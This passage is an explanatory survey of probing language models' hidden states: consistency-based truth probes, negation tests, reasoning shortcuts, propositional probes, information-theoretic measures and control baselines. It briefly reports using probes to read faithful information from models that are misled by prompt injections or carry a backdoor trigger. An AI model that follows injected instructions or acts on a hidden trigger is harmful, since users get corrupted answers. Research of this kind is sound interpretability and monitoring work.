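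Their second theorem covers probes whose answers lie between 0 and 1. Under a slightly corrected version of the loss, reversing such a probe's answers on any set of questions leaves the loss unchanged.

The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that a linear probe could express them or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla-70B, a Google DeepMind model. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of a set of film-review prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy at classifying the reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes instead sorted the prompts by their last word, with 100% accuracy.

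Real prompts often contain people's opinions, though they rarely end in "Banana". When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted what Alice thought of the film rather than whether the review was positive. In another version of the prompt, Alice dislikes capitalism and so always misclassifies texts about companies. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but remained accurate on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights.

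Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes in the first Alice experiment may not have represented an opinion. They could have detected only whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in a prompt matched. Either way, training with a logical loss produced probes that detected something other than the sentiment of the review.

CCS's success seems to come mostly from constructing the contrast pairs, with little added by the consistency rule that probabilities should sum to 1. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the direction in which data vary most, does not use this rule. Yet when applied to the differences between the hidden states in each pair, PCA agreed with CCS more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would.

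### Truth under "not", "and" and "or"

When a truth probe is trained with labels, the labels determine which side is "true", and logic can be used to test the probe. If the probe detects truth, its output should flip when "not" is added to a sentence. A probe that has only learned that "cheetah" and "mammal" go together would correctly classify "A cheetah is a mammal" as true, but would also classify "A cheetah is not a mammal" as true.

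Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found failures of this kind. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) report in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that Levinstein and Herrmann reproduced both CCS and an earlier labelled probe, and that neither generalised to negated statements, even when the training data included them.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the fault lies more with the language models than with the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on ordinary statements about six topics, such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, then tested the probes on negated versions of the statements. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one.

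| Frozen model | Topics, out of six, on which probes generalised to "not" |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat versions | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base version | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct version | 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. The trend is clear, but they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe barely better than chance would pass. This low threshold makes the zeros for Llama-2-7B especially striking. The zeros are also relevant to the dispute with Levinstein and Herrmann, because the same four kinds of probe failed on one model and succeeded on another.

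They then tested Llama-3.1-8B on statements joined by "and" or "or". Every probe scored above 0.5, although scores for "or" were lower on three of the topics. They think the task requires the model to judge both halves, interpret the connective and work out whether the whole statement is true.

However, a probe could pass without either of the last two steps. Suppose it averages the truth of the two halves, giving 1 if both are true, 0.5 if one is and 0 if neither is. True "and" statements then get 1 and false ones get 0.5 or 0, while true "or" statements get 1 or 0.5 and false ones get 0. Within each type, every true statement ranks above every false one, so the AUROC is 1.0 even though the average ignores the connective. To test whether the model distinguishes "and" from "or", one would have to use the same cut-off for both and check whether "A or B" counts as true, and "A and B" as false,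 when only A is true.

The sentences before a statement can also change whether it is true. Schouten and Bloem, who had both worked on the Logic Tensor Probe, studied this with colleagues in four models, two versions of Llama-2 and two of OLMo-7B. In one example, the premise describes a picture of four children playing in some water, and the hypothesis is that the children are wet. They measured how much adding the premise changed a truth probe's rating of the hypothesis, and compared this with the effect of text that should make no difference.

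Suppose the hypothesis has a probability of 0.5 on its own and 0.8 after the premise, an effect of 0.3. If random characters in place of the premise raise it to 0.65, the error is 0.15, half the real effect. Schouten and colleagues found that the probes generally responded to relevant premises, but often responded to irrelevant text too. Which errors occurred depended on the layer, the model and the dataset.

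They also considered what should happen if the text states that the premise is incorrect. A model that accepts what the text states should become less confident that the children are wet, while a model that relies on its own estimate of whether the premise is true should ignore the statement. No probe can meet both expectations perfectly, so "true" has at least two meanings here. The invented animals from the previous section would need the first meaning, because "Blickets are carnivores" is true only in the text.

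### Why rules don't fix meanings

The trouble with CCS is one case of a wider problem in neurosymbolic learning called *reasoning shortcuts*, in which a system satisfies its formulas and makes correct predictions using predicates that don't mean what their names suggest. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the problem and gives the example of a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The car can follow this rule perfectly with a "red light" predicate that also responds to pedestrians. The mistake becomes dangerous if a second rule lets the car go in an emergency as long as there are no pedestrians.

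The same thing can happen to a probe for macroclasses. Imagine training one without any labelled sentences, on a knowledge base of just two rules:

∀x (isOfMacroclass(x, Carnivore) ∨ isOfMacroclass(x, Herbivore))

∀x ¬(isOfMacroclass(x, Carnivore) ∧ isOfMacroclass(x, Herbivore))

Suppose the probe rates Gordon 0.9 for "carnivore" and 0.1 for "herbivore". With the product operators, the first rule has a truth value of 0.9 + 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.91 for Gordon, and the second has 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. Swapping the two ratings leaves both truth values at 0.91, because the rules are symmetric in the two names. A probe that labels every dog a herbivore and every cow a carnivore therefore satisfies the rules as well as the intended one does.

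The two groups needn't even have anything to do with diet. Dividing the sentences into those with an even number of letters and those with an odd number would satisfy both rules perfectly. CCS uses almost the same knowledge base, with "yes" and "no" in place of the macroclasses, and has the same weakness.

More rules don't necessarily help. We could add that German Shepherds are carnivores and cows are herbivores, but if the class predicate has no labels either, swapping "German Shepherd" with "cow" and "carnivore" with "herbivore" leaves all four rules true. An "if" rule can also be vacuously true. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) treats this as a separate kind of shortcut. In one of the paper's tasks, a network has to learn what a 6 looks like from the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when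 turned upside down. The network can satisfy the rule by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9, and then it learns nothing about 6s.

Before training anything, one could check whether the rules allow any wrong assignment of names. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, study this problem for systems with explicit rules, including Logic Tensor Networks. In their opening example, four kinds of image show the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules state only that the first and fourth add up to 3, and that the second and third do too. Eight assignments satisfy both rules, and only one of them is right. Labelling the second image as 1 also settles the third, but still leaves two assignments, because the first and fourth can trade places. (The paper gives the number as four, which is correct only if two kinds of image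 may share a digit.)

Takemura and colleagues prove that a knowledge base is unsafe if any two of its names can trade places. They also prove that checking only for such swaps, an obvious shortcut, would miss some unsafe knowledge bases. Suppose the rules state only that each of three digits is one more than the last, counting round from 2 to 0. No two digits can trade places, but all three can rotate, so that 0, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 0.

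They also prove that deciding whether the rules leave only the intended assignment is coNP-complete. One wrong assignment that satisfies the rules is enough to show that a knowledge base is unsafe, and checking that assignment is quick once someone has found it. No known method can quickly show, for every knowledge base, that no such assignment exists. A computer could try all 40,320 ways to rearrange the names of the eight macroclasses, but for the 753 animal classes the number of arrangements has more than 1,800 digits. The coNP-completeness result concerns the worst case, and a good solver can often avoid trying every arrangement. Takemura and colleagues built their checker on such a solver and tested it in eight benchmark domains.

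The Logic Tensor Probe makes this problem much smaller by using labelled atomic formulas. If "carnivore" and "herbivore" traded places, the training sentence "German Shepherd is a Carnivore" would have a truth value of 0.1 instead of 0.9, and reducing the loss would push the predicates back towards their intended meanings. Marconato and colleagues also list labelling the concepts directly as a remedy, though an expensive one. But labels fix a predicate's meaning only for the labelled examples, and the predicate could still just detect the word "carnivore". Labels also make the probe depend on what the labeller believes, which Burns and colleagues wanted to avoid.

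### From words to propositions

A probe can also produce logical formulas without using any logic in its training. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, set out to extract what a model represents about a text as a list of atomic formulas. For the text "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Peru", the list should be

LivesIn(Greg, Italy)

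LivesIn(Laura, Peru)

Finding the two names and the two countries doesn't establish who lives where. The model has to keep track of this too, and earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt suggests how. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) illustrates the idea with the sentence "The cup is blue and the bowl is green". The hidden state for "cup" has one component that identifies the word and another, called a binding ID, that matches a component in the hidden state for "blue". The hidden states for "bowl" and "green" share a different binding ID.

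Feng and colleagues froze Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to follow instructions, and restricted the texts to a small world of names, countries, occupations and foods. Their method has three steps.

1. A separate probe for each of the four categories looks at every token's hidden state at layer 20 of 40. It reports a value, such as "Italy", or nothing if no value fits well enough.
2. For each country, occupation or food it finds, the method compares the binding component of that hidden state with those of all the names.
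3. It assigns the item to the name with the most similar binding component. A country gives the predicate LivesIn, an occupation WorksAs and a food LikesToEat.

The probes in step 1 require very little training. The direction for "Italy" is the average hidden state for Italy minus the average over all countries. Finding the binding component is harder. Feng and colleagues developed an algorithm based on second derivatives to find it.

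Building formulas from parts reduces what a probe has to learn. With 20 names and 20 countries, there are 400 possible LivesIn formulas, but the method needs only 40 directions and one way to compare binding components. The binding component also uses information from the model's hidden states to separate statements about different people, which the Logic Tensor Probe has no clear way to do.

They built the probes using simple template sentences about two people. They then had GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite these as short stories and translate the stories into Spanish, and tested the probes on both. The score was the Jaccard index, which is the number of formulas that appear in both the probe's list and the correct list, divided by the number that appear in either. If the correct list has six formulas and the probe produces six, five of them correct, the index is 5/7, or about 0.71. On the stories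 and translations, the probes came within 10% of the score from asking the model directly.

Asking the model is simpler, so the probes are most useful when the model's answers are unreliable. Feng and colleagues tested three such cases: prompt injections (instructions hidden in the text), a backdoor (a trigger that makes the model misbehave), and gender bias. In all three, the probes' formulas were more faithful to the text than the model's answers. This supports their view that a model can represent a text correctly and still answer incorrectly, much as UnifiedQA seems to have done after the misleading prompts.

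The formulas are limited because the method infers the predicate from the category, so any country that it matches to Greg becomes a place where Greg lives. It would probably extract LivesIn(Greg, Italy) even from "Greg has never been to Italy". Chalmers cites this work as an early example of reading propositions from a model, but binding alone wouldn't be enough to draw his distinction between "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". The formulas also concern facts that the text states, so producing them doesn't require an inference like the one from Gordon's breed to his diet.

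Later work offers a possible way to read the predicate itself. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a small part of the hidden states that is laid out like a grid, with each cell corresponding to one combination of an entity and a relation. A probe might use a cell's position to identify "lives in" as the relation between Greg and Italy.

Reading formulas from hidden states goes back to *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), by Li, Nye and Andreas. They gave the language models BART and T5 texts that describe several beakers of coloured liquid and then give instructions that change the contents. To test a formula such as "the second beaker has a certain amount of green", they turned it into an English sentence and encoded it with the language model. They also averaged the hidden states of the eight tokens that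 describe that beaker at the start of the text. A trained classifier then compared the two and chose the most likely final contents. The encoders in these models attend in both directions, so the hidden states of a beaker's initial description can contain information about what happens to it later.

Feng and colleagues leave such changes to future work, and some evidence suggests they are difficult to read. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports experiments in which objects move between seven boxes. Probes of Llama-3.1-70B's hidden states at the final token did not find a consistent record of all the boxes' contents. The model might store the contents elsewhere or work them out only when a question requires it, so a complete list of formulas may not be available in any one place in the model.

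### Probes calculated from a formula

Feng and colleagues get the directions for names and countries from simple averages. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, calculated entire probes from a hypothesis about how models store sentences. On this hypothesis, every word is a *filler* and every grammatical position is a *role*, each with its own vector. The model combines each filler with its role by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, and then adds up the resulting tables. For "The actor will see the chef", this gives

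*f*(actor) ⊗ *r*(subject) + *f*(see) ⊗ *r*(verb) + *f*(chef) ⊗ *r*(object)

where ⊗ stands for the multiplication. The sum still allows each word to be recovered. To see how, leave out the verb and suppose that "actor" is (1, 2), "chef" is (3, 0), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (1, 1). The table for the actor as subject has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the table for the chef as object has the rows (3, 3) and (0, 0). Their sum has the rows (4, 3) and (2, 0).

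To recover the subject, we need a vector that gives 1 when multiplied by the subject role and 0 when multiplied by the object role, such as (1, −1). Multiplying each of the two rows by this vector gives 4 − 3 = 1 and 2 − 0 = 2, which form (1, 2), the vector for "actor". In the same way, the vector (0, 1) recovers (3, 0), the vector for "chef".

Hidden states don't come neatly arranged as tables, so Zhang and McCoy first trained an encoder to reproduce a frozen model's hidden states from the subject, verb and object of each sentence. The encoder learns the filler and role vectors, along with a matrix *W* and a constant vector *b* that turn the summed table into a hidden state. The coefficients of a probe for any role then follow by algebra:

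*W*_probe = *F* ( *u*ᵀ ⊗ *I* ) *W*⁺

From right to left, *W*⁺ approximately undoes *W*, the middle part uses the vector *u* to recover the filler in the chosen role (*I* is the identity matrix), and *F* compares the recovered vector with the vector for every word. A constant term removes the effect of *b*. Together, these steps form an ordinary linear probe, except that nobody has trained it to name the subject, verb or object.

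Zhang and McCoy tested this on sentences built from 77 occupations and five verbs. They used three language models, Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, and three models that turn sentences into vectors for uses such as search. In the language models, they read the hidden state at each sentence's final full stop. The calculated probes were about as accurate as trained ones. This was also true in small networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers. In those networks, the calculated probes also tended to do badly at the same positions as the trained ones.

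The method involves training, because the encoder learns from the frozen model's hidden states and someone has to specify which word fills which role. But it constrains the probes more than ordinary training does. Two separately trained probes could detect "chef" as a subject and as an object in unrelated ways, whereas the calculated probes have to use the same vector for "chef" in both roles. Their success is therefore evidence that the models themselves reuse some of the same structure. In a further test, the encoder generalised to combinations of word and role that were missing from its training data.

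The encoder fit the language models less closely, accounting for more than 60% of the variation in their hidden states, compared with more than 90% for the sentence-vector models. That was still enough for accurate probes, since a probe for the subject needs only the part of the hidden state that depends on the subject.

Together, the three probes can turn the hidden state of a full stop into an atomic formula, see(actor, chef). The role vectors serve the same purpose as the Logic Tensor Probe's learned queries. But every sentence in the probing experiment has the same word order, so the probe for the subject might be detecting the first noun instead. Testing it on "The chef will be seen by the actor" would help to distinguish the two, because the first noun in that sentence is not the one who sees.

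## What a high score shows, and the controls it needs

A hidden state can't contain more information about a label than the text the model computed it from. A probe's score therefore reflects how easily one kind of probe can extract information already in the text, and the model's reasoning is only one thing that can make extraction easy.

### The information limit

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If the eight macroclasses are equally common, someone who knows nothing about an animal is three bits short of knowing its macroclass, which is the equivalent of three yes-or-no questions. The mutual information between a label *T* and a hidden state *R* is the amount of uncertainty that *R* removes:

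*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

Here *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty before seeing the hidden state and *H*(*T* | *R*) is what remains afterwards.

The sentence "Gordon is a German Shepherd" removes all three bits of uncertainty, because mutual information measures what a perfect reader could learn, and that reader already knows which breeds belong to which macroclass.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved that BERT's hidden states for a sentence contain exactly as much information about a label as the sentence does. The proof assumes that BERT never gives two tokens in different contexts exactly the same vector, so one could in principle recover the sentence from the hidden states. They conclude that a perfect probe would tell us only about language, not about BERT.

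Real probes are far from perfect, and a more useful definition takes their limits into account. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) starts from encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans even if nobody can decipher them. The paper defines information relative to a family *V* of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes:

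*I_V*(*X* → *Y*) = *H_V*(*Y*) − *H_V*(*Y* | *X*)

The first term on the right is the lowest average loss that any predictor in *V* can achieve without the input, and the second is the lowest with the input. If *V* includes every possible function, the result is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, processing the input can increase usable information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of decrypting a message.

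For example, suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, each 1 or −1 at random, and the label is "yes" when they match. The numbers determine the label, but a linear probe can do no better than guess, so the usable information is 0 bits. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers and stores the product, a linear probe can read the label perfectly, and the usable information is 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about any label that a representation encodes in a highly nonlinear form. Similarly, a model that has learned about dogs could turn the name of Gordon's breed into a vector from which a simple probe can read "carnivore".

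### Powerful probes or simple ones

Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex. A probe's average loss can't be lower than the uncertainty about *T* that remains given the hidden states, so *H*(*T*) minus the loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. If *H*(*T*) is 3 bits for macroclasses and a linear probe has a loss of 0.5 bits, the hidden states contain at least 2.5 bits of information about the macroclass. If a larger network lowers the loss to 0.2, they contain at least 2.8, so the linear probe's figure was an underestimate. On this view, there is no difference between a hidden state encoding a property and a probe learning to predict it.

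Other researchers prefer simple probes because they want to know what form the information takes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from hidden states that preserve the text. Such a probe could recover the words "German Shepherd" and use its own weights to map them to the macroclass. Pimentel and colleagues accept that simple probes may show whether information is in a form that other components can easily use. They call this "ease of extraction" and urge researchers to define it more precisely.

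Their experiments compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. For each estimate, they trained 50 probe networks and kept the best. In theory, BERT's vectors can't contain less information about a word's part of speech than fastText's. Yet BERT's estimate was higher in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish fastText's was higher by 0.13 bits. With a finite training set, the estimate depends on how easy the information is to learn as well as how much there is, even when it comes from the best of 50 probes.

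A limited probe is better than an ideal one for testing whether a model has inferred that Gordon is a carnivore. An ideal probe would succeed at every layer, including layer 0, where the model has not yet done any reasoning. However, a limited probe may miss information that the model can use.

### Replacing the labels or the hidden states

Manigrasso and colleagues used two baselines, shuffled labels and random features. Both can show when a score comes only from some labels being common. But shuffling also breaks every link between words and labels. One sentence about a German Shepherd might now be labelled "carnivore" and another "herbivore", so a probe can't learn which label goes with the breed. The resulting low score doesn't show whether the original probe had memorised the breed's label.

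Random features don't identify the words in a sentence. A probe that beats this baseline is using information about the text from the hidden states, but information about which words appear would be enough to beat it.

An untrained copy of the model is a much stronger comparison. It has the same layers with random weights, so its hidden states still differ from word to word and its attention still mixes tokens, but it has learned nothing about animals. If a probe predicts macroclasses equally well from that copy, the language model's training contributed nothing to the score.

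### Control tasks and selectivity

A control task tests whether a probe could have memorised a label for each word. Hewitt and Liang built one for part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as "plural noun". They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. There is no grammar to discover in such labels, so a probe can only learn them one word at a time. The difference in accuracy between the two tasks is the probe's selectivity:

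selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested this on the first layer of ELMo, an older language model. The table gives percentages, with selectivity in percentage points.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

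The larger network was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe at real tags but 21.6 points better at random ones. Its high accuracy on real tags is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular method of constraining probes at the time, didn't help consistently.

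Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise, which helps with both the linguistic task and the control task.

The animal experiment could have used a similar control, in which each of the 753 classes gets a random macroclass that stays the same in every sentence, and the probe is trained again. Even a linear probe might score very well on these random labels. If each class had a single vector of 4,096 numbers, the probe would have 4,096 coefficients per macroclass to satisfy 753 requirements, so it could fit any assignment perfectly unless some class's vector were a linear combination of the others. Since the test sentences contain the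 same classes as the training sentences, memorised labels would still be correct in the test.

Some researchers object to using selectivity to choose between probes. Pimentel and colleagues argue that memorisation is part of knowing a language, so researchers shouldn't prefer a probe because it memorises poorly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different problem. Its method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but another test in the paper indicated the opposite. The control task's random labels are unrelated to grammar, but learning them still depends on how clearly the hidden states identify each word. A high control score can therefore come from the hidden states as well as from the probe.

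Researchers still use control tasks, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a standard baseline. The best control task depends on what the probe might exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might only be detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis score higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

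### Counting the cost of learning

Accuracy alone doesn't show how many labelled examples a probe needed. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) therefore measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states.

One way to do this is to send the labels in blocks. After each block, the sender and receiver train identical probes on the labels sent so far and use the probes' predictions to compress the next block, which takes fewer bits when the predictions are good.

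If someone sent the macroclass of each of the 753 animal classes in turn, and the labels were random, earlier labels wouldn't help to predict later ones, so each would take three bits and the total would be 2,259. With the real labels, the first 100 might also take three bits each, until the probe learned that similar animals share a macroclass. If the remaining 653 then took half a bit each, the total would be about 627 bits. A large probe might eventually fit both sets of labels perfectly, but the description lengths would still be very different, so the method doesn't require researchers to tune a probe until it becomes selective.

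### Comparing the probe with the text

Neither selectivity nor description length can detect a misleading clue that correlates with the real labels. Such a clue makes the real labels easier to learn but not the random ones, so it improves both measures.

Ramos Fernandez (2026), in *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference*, trained probes to tell whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The probes had high selectivity in the middle and later layers, even for Japanese in a mostly English model that did badly when asked directly. But in the English data, the two sentences shared 61% of their words on average when one followed from the other, 66% when one contradicted the other and 36% when the pair was neutral. A probe could use this overlap to recognise many of the neutral pairs and still have high selectivity.

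The remedy is to train a classifier on the suspected clue and compare its score with the probe's. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama 3 models recognise rhetorical parallels in Augustine's Latin sermons. Given one phrase, a probe had to rank other phrases from the same sermon by how closely they paralleled it. The score was mean average precision, which is 1 if every true parallel comes first. The best probe on the smallest model's hidden states scored 0.93. Ranking the phrases by their distance from the given phrase scored 0.98, and adding the hidden states to the distance made practically no difference.

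Subtracting a baseline's score from the probe's can be misleading if each has different information. *Conditional probing* (2021) solves this by training two probes. One gets the baseline features along with a row of zeros, and the other gets the baseline features along with the hidden state. The improvement is the usable information that the hidden state adds:

*I_V*(hidden state → label | baseline) = *H_V*(label | baseline) − *H_V*(label | baseline, hidden state)

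Suppose layer 0 and layer 16 each provide one bit about the macroclass, and a probe with both gets 1.6 bits. Layer 16 then adds 0.6 bits to what layer 0 provides. Subtracting one layer's separate score from the other's would give zero.

Researchers can also keep whole groups of examples out of training, as in the stronger version of the animal experiment described earlier. With arguments, this would mean testing the probe on logical structures that aren't in the training set, so that it can't succeed by memorising which conclusion goes with which pattern of premises.

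### What the Logic Tensor Probe lacked

| Control | Rival explanation it can reveal | Did Manigrasso and colleagues use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Some labels are much more common than others | Yes |
| Random features | The score doesn't depend on the text | For OpenLLaMA only |
| Untrained copy of the model | Telling words apart is enough | No |
| Control task | The probe memorised a label for each word | No |
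| Description length | The probe needed many examples to learn the link | No |
| Text-only baseline | The wording gives away the answer | No |
| Held-out classes or structures | The probe learned each case separately | No; the test sentences were new, but their names and classes were not |

The probe's design makes the missing controls more important. A probe restricted to the final token can succeed only if the model has moved information about the animal to that token. The Logic Tensor Probe's attention layer can read "Shepherd" or "carnivorous" directly at any depth, so the probe may be performing computation that a reader would attribute to the model.

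The probe's predicates are small networks, and Hewitt and Liang found that similar networks were much better than linear probes at memorising random labels. Nobody has measured the Logic Tensor Probe's selectivity, so we don't know how much it memorises. Replacing the networks with linear classifiers, and the attention layer with a fixed choice of token, would show how much of the score depends on those two components.

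### A model that always answers yes

Comparing a probe's high score with the model's own output can change what the score means. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, a set of premises and a possible conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. They wrote out 30 logical structures in 20 subject areas each, for a total of 600 arguments. Each argument appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differed by a single change in meaning.

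The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%. It still answered YES with the options in the opposite order, and it also answered YES to 503 more false conclusions generated with fixed rules.

They then trained linear probes on 29 structures at a time and tested them on the thirtieth. At layer 18, the probes classified 89.8% of the conclusions correctly and had an AUROC of 0.964, with no structure below 0.90. The AUROC was at most 0.60 up to layer 4 and levelled off around layer 16, so the word-level information in the early layers wasn't enough to classify the conclusions reliably.

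Several comparisons test what information the probe used. The number of words that a conclusion shares with its premises gave an AUROC of 0.759, and a separate text encoder gave 0.642. Probing the model without the premises in its input gave 0.817, and replacing them with another argument's premises gave 0.828. Much of the signal therefore came from the conclusion alone, and true conclusions may have sounded more plausible than false ones. When the false conclusion was a negated sentence, the conclusion alone gave 0.933.

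Some of the signal clearly depended on the premises. When the false conclusion swapped two participants' roles but kept the same words, the probe scored only 0.592 with the conclusion alone, compared with 0.915 when the model was also given the premises. This is the experiment's strongest evidence that the model had related the conclusion to the premises.

The model's output scores contained information about which conclusions were valid, even though its answers did not. Before a model answers, it computes a score for every possible next token, and Villuri and colleagues subtracted the score for NO from the score for YES. This margin was always positive, so the model always answered YES. But the margin was usually larger for valid conclusions, and it ranked them above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, without any probe.

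The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the point where the answer changes. Answering YES only when the margin was above about 2.93 raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. This threshold was chosen without using the structure on which it was tested. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well, but requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt similarly raised accuracy to 81.4% and moved the average margin almost exactly to zero.

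Across 90 combinations of model, wording and answer labels, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Changing the threshold didn't help when the labels were arbitrary letters. In one such case, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round.

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three ways a model's answers can be uninformative. In *miscalibration*, the margin ranks the cases well but falls on one side of the threshold, so changing the threshold corrects the answers. In *concealment*, a probe succeeds but the margin is close to chance, so recovering the information requires access to the hidden states. In *absence*, both the probe and the margin are close to chance, and linear probes have found no information to recover. The logic results for the 0.6B model show mostly miscalibration, with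 a small amount of concealment in the gap between the margin's score of 0.887 and the probe's 0.964.

One task tested whether the method would give a negative result. In it, an ant walks around a grid, and the model has to judge whether a proposed final position is correct. Every false position was the true endpoint of another path, so a probe given only the proposed position scored exactly 0.500. The 0.6B model again always answered YES.

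| Model and task | Accuracy of its answers | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, logic | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B, logic | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B, logic | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, grid paths of 2–3 steps | 50% | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, grid paths of 4–6 steps | 50% | 0.538 | 0.581 |

The probe found almost nothing on the longer paths, as expected if the model can't follow them. On the shorter paths, its advantage over the margin was larger than in the logic task. Accuracy dropped from the 4B to the 8B model because 113 of the 8B model's 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the margin with a fitted threshold avoided this problem and gave 94.2% accuracy.

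The same researchers also had models write their own conclusions. Ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted whether the 4B model's conclusions were correct with an AUROC of 0.947, while probes on the hidden states reached only 0.818. Probes had looked more successful with rough keyword-based labels, because those labels partly reflected the wording of the answers.

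These experiments used artificial English problems and models with at most 8 billion weights, but they suggest an easy test for the Logic Tensor Probe. One could ask OpenLLaMA whether Gordon is a carnivore and record its margin between "Yes" and "No". If the margin ranked the animals as well as the probe did, the probe would have found nothing beyond what the model's output already provides.

### When the label and the source coincide

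Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, studied whether a model represents deduction, induction and abduction differently. Deduction draws conclusions that must follow, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation. They took 250 questions of each kind from a single dataset: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 in Qwen3-14B identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

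A probe trained to name the dataset was also right every time, which was inevitable because "deductive" and "from LogiQA" labelled exactly the same questions. The datasets also differ in vocabulary and style, and αNLI has two answer options instead of four. The probe could have used any of these differences.

Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the format from the hidden states. They used regression to predict each hidden state from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's reply, and subtracted the prediction. A new probe on what remained was right about 33.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. They conclude that format accounts for all of the original result.

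That conclusion goes too far, because subtracting the effect of the dataset also subtracts the effect of the reasoning. Suppose that along some direction, the hidden states average 2 for deduction, 0 for induction and −2 for abduction. The regression learns these averages as the effects of LogiQA, ARC-Challenge and αNLI, and subtracting them leaves an average of 0 for each, whether the difference came from the datasets' style or from a real representation of deduction. The paper acknowledges that the procedure may remove genuine signal, and leaves to future work a version that would remove only the effects of the number of options and the length of the reply.

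Another check has a puzzling result. The paper reports 33.3% accuracy for a classifier given only the number of options, but such a classifier should be right two-thirds of the time, since it can identify every αNLI question and guess correctly on half of the rest.

The researchers also tested whether the directions that separated the datasets affected the model's answers. They used steering, which means adding a vector to the model's hidden states during a run. The vector pointed from the average hidden state for one kind of reasoning to the average for another. With steering, the model correctly answered 40.0% of a set of questions it had previously got wrong. Random vectors of the same length achieved 31.7% on average, and 5 of the 20 did at least as well as the chosen vector, which gives *p* = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1), or about 0.286. The difference is therefore not statistically significant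 by the usual standards. But the test used at most 15 questions, so the gap is only about one question, and the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

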